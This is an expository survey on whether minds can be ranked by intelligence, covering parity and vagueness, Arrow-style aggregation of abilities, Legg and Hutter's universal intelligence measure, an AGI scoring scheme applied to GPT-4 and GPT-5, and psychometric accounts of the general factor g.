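A defender of parity can also argue by small steps. If Smith were bad enough at mathematics, Jones would clearly be smarter. Smith's mathematics could then improve a little at a time until she reached her real level. It is hard to believe that one tiny improvement could turn two people who can be compared into two who can't. If no step does this, the real Smith and Jones can be compared. Since neither is smarter and they are not equal, they must stand in some fourth relation.

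The same reasoning also leads to a conclusion nobody accepts. It is just as hard to believe that one tiny improvement to Smith could stop Jones from being clearly smarter, and if no step does that, Jones is clearly smarter than the real Smith. Arguments by small steps go wrong in the same way for "tall" and "bald", so this one gives little reason to prefer parity to vagueness. Defenders of parity also need to explain what it adds. For Smith and Jones, "in the same league" might mean only that neither is ahead on every admissible weighting and that the gap is never very large.

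### Are they incomparable?

On the incomparability view, neither Smith nor Jones is smarter, they are not equal, and no further relation holds between them. The best argument for this view is that if nothing sets the weights, we shouldn't pretend that one of the usual relations must hold. A partial order is then a complete description of how minds compare. Sen has suggested that our ordinary notion of economic inequality may be partial in the same way.

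The indeterminacy and incomparability views can both use the rule of agreement, but the rule has a different meaning on each. On the indeterminacy view, when admissible weightings disagree, "Smith is smarter than Jones" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. On the incomparability view, the sentence is false, because to be smarter is to win on every admissible weighting.

Dorr and colleagues think the view that two people can be incomparable in intelligence conflicts with the logic of ordinary comparisons. The inference "Jones isn't as smart as Smith, so Smith is smarter than Jones" sounds valid, but if the two are incomparable, its premise is true and its conclusion is false.

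Their other main argument starts from the obvious-sounding principle that anyone who is smart is smarter than anyone who isn't. Suppose that Smith counts as smart after her short course but didn't before it, and that Jones is incomparable with her at both times. If Jones is smart, he is smarter than Smith was before the course, and if he isn't, she is smarter than him after it. Either way, he is comparable with her at one of those times, which contradicts the supposition.

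So the line between smart and not smart can't fall between Smith before the course and Smith after it. But incomparable pairs like this should exist at every level of ability, linking people in a chain from the bottom to the top. Then the line can't fall anywhere, so either everyone is smart or nobody is. To avoid this result, someone who believes in incomparability has to give up the principle or explain why the chain breaks somewhere.

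*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the version of this argument about "good" and "better", and maintains that some things may be incomparable in value. A defender of incomparability could also say that the principle seems obvious only because we usually think of people well above or well below the line. Smith is only just above it after the course, and it is less obvious that she must be smarter than everyone who falls just short in a quite different way.

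### Can any two things be compared after all?

Dorr and colleagues conclude that all comparatives obey a principle they call Comparability, which says that if x and y can both be assessed for some quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. The requirement that both can be assessed excludes questions such as whether the number five is bluer than the number six. The word must also keep the same meaning throughout, unlike "long" when it describes the duration of a seminar and the physical length of Fifth Avenue.

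They agree that we can't say whether Smith or Jones is smarter, and they attribute this to vagueness. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but the speaker means that he isn't definitely either. Similarly, "neither is smarter, and they aren't equally smart" may mean only that none of the three relations definitely holds. Comparability is therefore compatible with ignorance or indeterminacy about which relation holds, but not with incomparability, or with parity as a fourth relation.

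Dorr and colleagues base much of their case on which inferences sound valid. Critics might say that these inferences sound valid only because people have generalised from easy pairs. Dorr and colleagues answer that a pattern can hold nearly all the time without sounding valid. "This is food, so it isn't a pecan pie" is almost always right, but it doesn't sound valid. This is a good reason to take the inferences seriously. Still, Comparability doesn't help us rank anyone. It implies that Smith is smarter, Jones is smarter, or they are equal, but not which of these is true.

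### Where the middle begins and ends

All of these answers allow for clear cases. Jones would be clearly smarter if Smith's mathematics were bad enough, and Smith would be if it were good enough. The answers differ in how they explain the cases in between, and in how well they explain why it is unclear where those cases begin and end.

On the indeterminacy view, the middle contains the cases where admissible weightings rank the two minds differently, so its edges depend on which weightings are admissible. In the table, Jones has 9 for quick wits and 5 for mathematics. Smith has 5 for quick wits, and only her mark for mathematics changes.

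| Weight allowed for mathematics | Jones is clearly smarter if Smith's mark is below | Smith is clearly smarter if her mark is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 per cent | 6.3 | 17 |
| 30 to 70 per cent | 6.7 | 14.3 |
| 35 to 65 per cent | 7.2 | 12.4 |

The meaning of "smart" doesn't seem to allow a weight of 30 per cent but forbid 29. So "admissible" is vague as well, and Smith, with a mark of 13, is a borderline case of being a borderline case. Klein doubted that this kind of observation proves the edges are vague. He thought each conversation could have a definite boundary that we have no particular reason to defend, and that shifts a little when someone speaks as if it were elsewhere. Either way, nobody should expect to find one exact mark at which Smith becomes clearly smarter than Jones.

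The ignorance view can explain the edges as places where our knowledge gradually runs out. The edges are harder to explain in terms of parity or incomparability. If the zone of incomparable cases has sharp edges, they are as mysterious as an exact weight for mathematics. If its edges are vague, we need vagueness as well as incomparability, and vagueness alone might have been enough.

In 1997, Broome tried to show that incomparability and vagueness can't be combined, using what he called the collapsing principle. For our pair, this means that if Jones is not smarter than Smith, and it is not definitely false that Smith is smarter than Jones, then Smith is smarter. Suppose there were a zone of incomparable cases with a vague upper edge. At that edge, Jones would not be smarter, and it would be vague whether Smith was. Smith would then be smarter by the principle, so the edge couldn't be vague.

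Critics have attacked the collapsing principle itself. *The case for comparability* gives a counterexample in which a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue. It is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet, and therefore whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle leads to a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case and applies to nothing otherwise. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) also calls the principle dubious.

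*Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) presents a formal model of value that allows both incomparability and vagueness, which is evidence that incomparability with vague edges is at least coherent. Broome now distinguishes "soft" incommensurateness, which is vagueness, from a "hard" kind, which isn't. He gives two arguments that incommensurateness is generally soft, but admits that neither is conclusive. For Smith and Jones, vagueness alone would explain both the unsettled middle and its blurred edges. This is a reason to prefer the soft diagnosis, though it doesn't prove that hard cases are impossible.

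### What more testing could settle

Which of these answers is right affects what we should do when we can't rank two people. If we don't know how good Smith and Jones are at mathematics, we should test them again. Longer tests reduce the influence of luck, and may show that Smith's lead in mathematics is large enough to put her ahead on every admissible weighting, or that she has no lead at all.

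If the comparison is indeterminate, testing will eventually stop helping. Two examiners could agree on every score and still differ about who is smarter because they weight the scores differently, and more questions wouldn't settle the disagreement. The same is true if Smith and Jones are on a par or incomparable. Even if there were a hidden fact about the exact weights, testing wouldn't reveal it, because it would be a fact about the word "smart" rather than about the two people.

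The examiners can ask a narrower question. A university choosing a mathematics student can give most weight to mathematics and pick Smith, while a radio station choosing a guest for a live panel show can give most weight to quick wits and pick Jones. Both can be right because each is choosing for its own needs, without having found out who is smarter.

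## Can many abilities be combined into one score without an arbitrary choice?

The university could put most weight on mathematics because it was choosing a mathematics student. A score for intelligence in general has no such purpose, so anyone who wants one needs some other reason to combine abilities in one way rather than another. Besides choosing weights, they have to decide how far a great strength can make up for a great weakness, and how marks for one ability compare with marks for another.

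### Four rules and two winners

The profiles P = (9, 9, 1) and Q = (6, 6, 6) list scores for memory, reasoning and spatial skill. All four rules in this table treat the three abilities alike.

| Rule | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.3 | 6 | P |
| Median (the middle mark) | 9 | 6 | P |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three marks multiplied together) | 4.3 | 6 | Q |
| Minimum (the lowest mark) | 1 | 6 | Q |

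With the average, a point gained on one ability makes up for a point lost on any other. With the geometric mean, doubling P's spatial score from 1 to 2 would raise the result as much as doubling P's memory score from 9 to 18. With the minimum, only the lowest score counts, so P's strengths can't make up for poor spatial skill.

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family of scores, found by raising each mark to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. When p is 1, the score is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. P scores higher than Q when p is above about 0.79, and lower when p is below that. It is hard to think of any fact about intelligence that would settle whether p should be 0.7 or 0.9.

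The scale used for the marks can change the winner, just as the rule for combining them can. With the original marks, P leads Q by 19 to 18. Suppose a psychologist instead records the square root of each memory mark. Anyone who was ahead on memory is still ahead, but P becomes (3, 9, 1), with a sum of 13, and Q becomes about (2.4, 6, 6), with a sum of 14.4, so Q now leads. If memory marks show only who is ahead of whom, the original marks and their square roots contain the same information, and the winner depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

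### Arrow's theorem for abilities

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining people's preferences into one social ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent" by treating each underlying dimension as a voter. For abilities, the conditions are:

- Marks carry order only, and nobody can compare a mark for one ability with a mark for another. Re-marking an ability in a way that keeps its order must leave the overall ranking unchanged.
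- The rule produces a total order.
- The rule works for every possible set of profiles.
- A mind that is ahead on every ability is ahead overall.
- How two minds compare depends only on their own marks, and not on anyone else's.
- There is no single ability that settles every comparison between minds that differ on it.

If there are at least three minds to rank, no rule meets all six conditions. Any rule that meets the first five must let one ability decide the ranking.

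The case of two abilities shows why. Suppose A is ahead on memory and B on reasoning. Since only order counts, the size of each lead can't matter, so every pair that splits this way must get the same result. That result can't be a tie. If it were, we could improve A slightly on both abilities while leaving her behind B on reasoning. She would then rank above her old self, because she is better at both, but she would still tie with B, who tied with her old self. So either the person with the better memory wins every split, or the person with the better reasoning does.

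Having a panel of judges vote doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. Christian List's *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (2002) extends Arrow's framework to groups whose members each rank the options on several dimensions. Even if members' preferences within each dimension follow a pattern that normally makes majority voting work well, any procedure that meets Arrow-type conditions makes one dimension dominant.

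### Which condition to give up

If all six conditions applied to the word "intelligent", we could say that one person has a better memory than another, but never that one is more intelligent overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most words of this kind, because people use them successfully without having a single dimension in mind, so at least one condition must be wrong. They would keep the condition that a mind ahead on every ability is ahead overall, which they call almost incontestable, and they see little reason to let one ability decide the overall ranking.

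Excluding unrealistic ability profiles, such as extremely high verbal intelligence with extremely poor spatial reasoning, may not remove the need for an arbitrary choice, because similar impossibility results hold for many restricted sets of profiles. The restriction also suits people better than machines, since few people have such uneven abilities but a pocket calculator does.

Letting other minds affect the comparison can reverse the ranking of two minds even though neither has changed. Suppose a mind gets one point for each other mind it beats on each ability. When only P and Q take the test, P wins by 2 points to 1. If three weaker minds, (3, 3, 3), (2, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 2), also take it, Q wins by 10 points to 8, because Q beats all three on every ability, while P beats them on everything except spatial skill.

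We could instead give up part of the demand for a total order. Under majority rule, one mind ranks above another if it is ahead on more abilities. For A = (3, 2, 1), B = (1, 3, 2) and C = (2, 1, 3), this puts B above A, A above C, and C above B, which is a circle. Dominance avoids circles but, in D'Ambrosio and Hedden's view, leaves too many pairs unranked. Mathematicians have proved that each of these rules is the only one to meet a certain set of conditions, but this doesn't settle whether the choice is arbitrary, because both proofs assume that all dimensions count equally. Fairness is a reason to count voters equally, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden see no such reason for dimensions.

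The remaining option, and the most natural for intelligence, is to treat marks as more than rankings. If abilities have interval scales, and we can compare a unit of one with a unit of another, a weighted sum meets all the other conditions. If every ability has a ratio scale, which requires a true zero, and no marks are negative, we can use a weighted geometric mean without comparing units. Marking spatial skill out of 10,000 instead of 10 then multiplies everyone's combined score by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

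Neither formula specifies its weights, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that this leaves infinitely many versions of each. They conclude that comparisons with words like "intelligent" are probably vague, and they count a comparison as determinately true if it is true on every admissible aggregation rule. This extends the rule of agreement from different weights to different aggregation rules, including those with different values of p.

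### Abilities on different kinds of scale

A psychologist might time people's reactions in milliseconds, which gives a ratio scale, and have judges rank their essays, which gives only an order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that covers such mixtures. The theorem assumes that the abilities fall into two or more groups whose marks can't be compared with each other, and that a sufficiently small change in marks never overturns a clear ranking. Given conditions much like Arrow's, one group then determines every comparison, and the others don't even break ties.

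Turning everything into ranks would put the abilities on the same kind of scale, but we would lose how far apart the stopwatch times were. Turning the essay ranks into amounts would mean making up information the judges never gave. We could also let the slightest lead in one group of abilities outweigh any lead elsewhere, but Hedden and Nebel think this is too extreme for most concepts.

Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the condition that re-marking must never affect the ranking. The condition is meant for changes of unit, but it also covers real changes. Changing pounds to kilograms shouldn't change which of two things is bigger. But if someone doubles all the numbers in a table of lengths, the objects may be the same size as before, measured in half-inches instead of inches, or they may all be twice as long. The standard framework contains only numbers, so it can't distinguish the two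 cases. Hedden and Nebel replace the bare numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5.

This also solves the problem with square roots. If a rule sets how much remembering one more word is worth in spatial skill, someone who records square roots has to restate the rule to match, and P and Q stay in the same order. Changing the notation can't reverse a ranking unless we also change the rule. Hedden and Nebel's answer therefore blocks the proof that no acceptable rule exists, but it leaves a great many rules. They welcome this, because different concepts may need different rules, but we still need a reason to choose one for intelligence.

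### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to use the theory of computation to combine abilities without an arbitrary choice. Their measure uses every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, rather than a list of abilities. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns to change its guess.

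An agent's universal intelligence is:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E**

- π (pi) is the agent, described by what it would do next after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is after any history.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
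- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra digit of complexity.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

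Reward has the same unit in every environment, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter argue that a measure should, on average, reward agents for preferring the simpler pattern, and that their weighting does this.

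The resulting order looks sensible for simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well at chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight in the score. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above Deep Blue because it does slightly better than chance in a vast number of simple environments. An agent whose table goes back two steps generally ranks above one whose table goes back one. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

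Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone might accept the razor as advice about what to believe and still doubt that simple environments matter more to intelligence in exactly the proportion these weights set.

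### Choosing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no adjustable settings. They rejected a standard way of discounting distant rewards because each discount rate would have produced a different measure. But their measure still depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

They describe complexity as nearly independent of this choice. A fixed program can translate from one machine to another, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any environment's complexity. But a few extra digits change the weights a lot. Suppose a maze has complexity 10 and a number puzzle has complexity 13 on one machine, and the figures are reversed on another. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 on the puzzle, and agent B does the opposite. If we count only these two environments, A scores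 more than four times as much as B on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second.

Even a very short translation program can reverse the ranking of two agents. If it takes 10 binary digits in each direction, an agent's score can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. In the worst case, the leader's score falls by that factor and the other agent's rises by the same factor, so a lead is guaranteed to survive only if it is more than a millionfold.

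Marcus Hutter, who had helped devise the measure, and Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Deep Blue can be put at the top of the ranking by choosing a particular machine to run the programs. An environment could reward an agent for as long as it does exactly what Deep Blue would do, and never again after the first difference. The machine could then run this environment whenever a program begins with 0, and require every other program to begin with a hundred 1s. This machine is peculiar, but it can still run any program. It gives nearly all the weight to copying Deep Blue, which no agent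 does better than Deep Blue itself.

We can build an environment like this for any agent. If two agents would ever behave differently, the first will score higher in some environment and the second will score higher in another. If every reference machine were admissible, the rule of agreement therefore couldn't rank them, and we couldn't even place a simple learner above an agent that acts at random.

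Legg and Hutter say that translation programs between "reasonable" machines are short. This doesn't produce a unique score without an agreed test of which machines are reasonable, but it is a fair reason to ignore a machine built to favor Deep Blue. The simple learner would probably still score higher than Deep Blue on machines that weren't designed with chess in mind, because it gains a little in so many environments. For agents with more evenly matched strengths, the ranking could easily change with the choice of machine.

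The C-Test, devised by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, reduces this problem through its choice of questions. People taking it continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. It includes only questions for which one pattern is much simpler than any other that fits, so the right answer should be the same on any reasonable machine. Legg and Hutter note that this makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine. The test is narrower, though, because predicting sequences doesn't involve acting on an environment.

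### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every overall measure of intelligence faces a similar difficulty. They imagine someone who sorts cognitive tasks into types, weights the types, measures a system's performance on each, and combines the results. The formula might give a low score to any system that is very bad at an important type of task. If this formula, Model X, gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56, they argue, "there will always be a Model Y that yields a very different result" and is about as plausible.

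If "result" means the exact score, they are surely right. The average gives P 6.3 and the geometric mean gives it 4.3, and neither is more plausible as a measure of P's true intelligence. But different scores can still produce the same ranking. To show that all comparisons are arbitrary, we would need, for each one, an equally plausible Model Y that reverses it, and the difference in scores doesn't show that such models exist.

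A third mind, R = (2, 2, 2), is slightly better than P at spatial skill and much worse at everything else. P leads by 6.3 to 2 on the average and by 4.3 to 2 on the geometric mean. Among the rules with a power p, R overtakes P only if p is below about −1.5. A rule that harsh lets one weakness cancel almost any strength, and would rank a brilliant physicist who always gets lost below someone barely competent at everything. It is a much less plausible measure of intelligence than the average. P and Q, however, change order between two ordinary rules, so their comparison is unsettled.

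Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own position seems to allow some clear comparisons. They hold that intelligence is more general when it succeeds across a broader range of goals and environments, and they grant that chess machines are narrower than humans. So humans have more general intelligence than chess machines on almost any plausible metric, even though no exact score for either is correct.

They could reply that we find so few models plausible because we are human, and that the tasks we care about are a tiny part of all possible tasks. They think any attempt to weigh the whole range without bias is either hopeless or liable to produce very different composites that are equally plausible. This is a more serious challenge, because if we admit every environment and every weighting, no comparison holds under all of them. Anyone who defends clear comparisons has to exclude some environments for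 a reason beyond a preference for human skills.

An example from Legg and Hutter suggests a non-arbitrary limit on the weightings. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call this dumb luck, and hold that saying yes was the more intelligent choice given what the player knew. Similarly, if an environment rewards agents for copying Deep Blue, Deep Blue succeeds there without using any information about what earns the reward. If intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, this kind of success should count for little for any species or machine. That rules out the most extreme weightings, but it doesn't tell us how to rank P and Q.

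### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows how these choices affect a real score. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten domains, give each up to ten points to reward breadth, and add up the points. These are their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

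| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Other rules give very different totals for the same marks. With p at one half, GPT-4 gets 15 per cent and GPT-5 gets 49. With the geometric mean or the minimum, both get 0 because neither scores anything for storing long-term memories. Memory also takes up three of the ten domains, and averaging those three into one raises GPT-5 to about 65 per cent and GPT-4 to 29.

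So GPT-5's score of 57 per cent depends on the rule used to combine its abilities, and a different, reasonable rule could put it nearer to AGI or further away. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, a severe impairment similar to amnesia.

The order of the two models is much more secure. GPT-5 is ahead in seven domains and level in the other three, so it dominates GPT-4, and even the rules that give both models 0 only produce a tie. Someone could still dispute the tests or the list of domains, but changing the formula won't reverse the ranking.

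Comparing either model with a person is harder because the score for each ability is capped at ten. A model that knows far more than any educated adult gets no extra credit, so its knowledge can't make up for a poor memory. The cap is sensible for a checklist of human abilities, but using it to measure which mind is smarter overall assumes that being far better than humans at one thing can never make up for being worse at another.

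## Do human test scores show a single general intelligence?

People's abilities are rarely as uneven as GPT-5's. A child who does well at arithmetic is more likely than average to have a large vocabulary and a good memory. If people ranked in the same order on every ability, every weighting of those abilities would also give that order, and we wouldn't need to choose one. The closer people come to this, the more often we can rank two of them without deciding how much each ability counts.

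### The positive manifold

Spearman published the founding evidence in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He studied pupils at a village school and a "high class school", and tested how finely people could tell apart sounds, lights and weights. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* traces his main discovery to school grades, which showed that children who did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others.

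Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if people's standing on one test exactly matches their standing on the other, and 0 if doing well on one doesn't predict doing well on the other. The positive manifold is the finding that different mental tests all correlate positively. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, for instance, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

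### How to extract a general factor

Spearman explained the correlations with a single variable, the general factor or g. On his model, a person's score on any test has two parts:

**score = loading × g + remainder**

The scores and g are in standard deviations from the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread out, and most IQ tests set it at 15 points.) The loading is the correlation between the test and g. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, including skills specific to this test and luck on the day. If the remainders for different tests are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

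Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a spatial test 0.6. The model predicts three correlations:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and spatial: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and spatial: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice, psychologists know the correlations and have to calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between the other two tests gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8.

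Three tests provide only a weak check on the model, because some set of loadings will fit most sets of three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the check stronger. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and other figures would count against the model. Real data never fit perfectly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that come closest.

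Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or differences in test scores, that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, an average of about 50. Real batteries of tests give similar figures. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, analysed 97 samples with 52,340 people in total. The first round of analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which a second round reduced to one. The first factor accounted for an average of 45.9 per cent of the variance. The Psychologist pointed out that a general factor in every sample need not be the same factor each time, though it called a shared factor an obvious explanation.

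The share also depends on the method. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which used tests from a large British health study, the general factor accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in four tests. The first principal component, another common summary of the same scores, accounted for 55 per cent. A principal component is calculated from all the variance in the scores, including variance the tests don't have in common, so it usually accounts for more.

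By any of these figures, g leaves roughly half of the variance unexplained. Some of this is measurement error, and some comes from narrower abilities. According to *Beyond Simple Averaging*, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a standard way of organising mental abilities, puts g at the top, 16 broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

### What a common factor does for ranking

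In the earlier example of ten unrelated abilities, one mind dominated the other in only 1 pair out of 512. A common factor makes dominance much more likely. To see by how much, suppose that each of ten abilities has a loading of 0.7 on g, that ability levels follow a bell curve, and that the parts of each ability not explained by g are independent. Eve is d standard deviations above Finn on g.

1. On each ability, Eve's expected lead is 0.7 × d.
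2. Since g accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance in each ability, the remainder accounts for 0.51.
3. Both people have a remainder, so the difference between their remainders has a variance of 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, and a standard deviation of about 1.01.
4. Eve is ahead on a given ability unless the remainders favour Finn by more than 0.7 × d. Her chance of being ahead is Φ(0.7d ÷ 1.01), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.
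5. The remainders are independent, so her chance of being ahead on all ten is the chance for one ability, raised to the tenth power.

If Eve is two standard deviations higher, step 4 gives Φ(1.39), which is about 0.917. Raised to the tenth power, this is 0.42.

| Eve's lead on g, in standard deviations | Ahead on a given ability | Ahead on all ten | Ahead on the plain average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
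| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1% | 86% |
| 1 | 76% | 6% | 99% |
| 2 | 92% | 42% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Real abilities are messier than this illustration. Their loadings differ, and the remainders of two verbal abilities, for example, are likely to be related. But the table shows how comparisons between minds of the same kind can be clear in some cases and unsettled in others. When the two people are half a standard deviation apart, Finn is still ahead on three or four of the ten abilities on average, so the result may well depend on the weights. When they are four standard deviations apart, he is very unlikely to be ahead on any.

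When Eve is two standard deviations above Finn, he usually still beats her on at least one ability, but she is almost certain to have the higher average. Dominance, which requires her to do at least as well on every ability, would leave more than half of such pairs unranked. The rule of agreement can rank many of them, because Finn would come out ahead only if most of the weight went to the one or two abilities on which he beats her.

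Most pairs of people are closer together than this. Two people picked at random are at least two standard deviations apart on g about 16 per cent of the time, and at least four apart about once in 200 pairs. One person dominates the other in about one in six random pairs. That is far more often than 1 in 512, but in most pairs each person still does better than the other at something.

### The comparison with physical strength

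Scott Alexander compares intelligence with physical strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). When he says the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his own grandmother, he means Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and many other things. We use one word for all of these because they usually go together. There may be no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other lift more. Alexander thinks Einstein is smarter than a toddler in the same way that Tyson is stronger than the grandmother, but that comparing Einstein with Beethoven is more like comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger.

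He also notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. He argues that if 0.76 is high enough for "grip strength" to be a useful idea, 0.72 should be high enough for "intelligence". He thinks we could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight.

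The correlations explain why a single word is convenient, but Tyson would beat the grandmother on every measure of strength even if arm and grip strength were unrelated in the rest of the population. Correlations make such one-sided pairs common, as the table for Eve and Finn shows.

The relationship between two abilities can also be hard to interpret. Alexander reports that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander considers this remarkably high for someone picked out only for his chess, but also remarkably low if we expect the world's best chess player to be among the very best at other mental tasks.

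### The same correlations without a general ability

Spearman thought g was more than a summary of test scores. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he believed it tapped into "mental energy". Later psychologists have identified it with processing speed, working memory or the ability to learn. But other mechanisms would produce the same correlations without any general ability.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind contains many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated bonds, and each test uses 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250, so their correlation will be about 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. A factor analysis of these tests would find a general factor with a loading of about 0.7 for every test, as in the example of Eve and Finn, even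 though no bond contributes to every test.

Bartholomew and colleagues revived this idea in 2009. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, accept their finding that sampling and a general ability explain the positive manifold equally well statistically. But Thomson never said what the bonds were, and his model doesn't explain why verbal tests and spatial tests form separate clusters. Critics also say that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, which is odd if a high loading comes from sampling many bonds. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the findings behind this criticism are robust.

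Van der Maas's own explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of new words. In the mathematical model, which comes from ecology, each ability has its own limit, and growth in one raises the level the others reach.

Take two abilities whose limits, K₁ and K₂, are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. If each ability ends up higher than its limit by a fifth of the other's final level, then:

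**x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁**

In the solution to these equations, x₁ is proportional to K₁ + 0.2K₂, and x₂ is proportional to K₂ + 0.2K₁. Each ability's final level depends on both limits, so the two abilities correlate at about 0.38 even though the limits are uncorrelated. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all abilities help each other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a general factor with equal loadings. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from a set of scores taken at one time.

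Scores taken over time are more informative. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than two rival accounts, one of them based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

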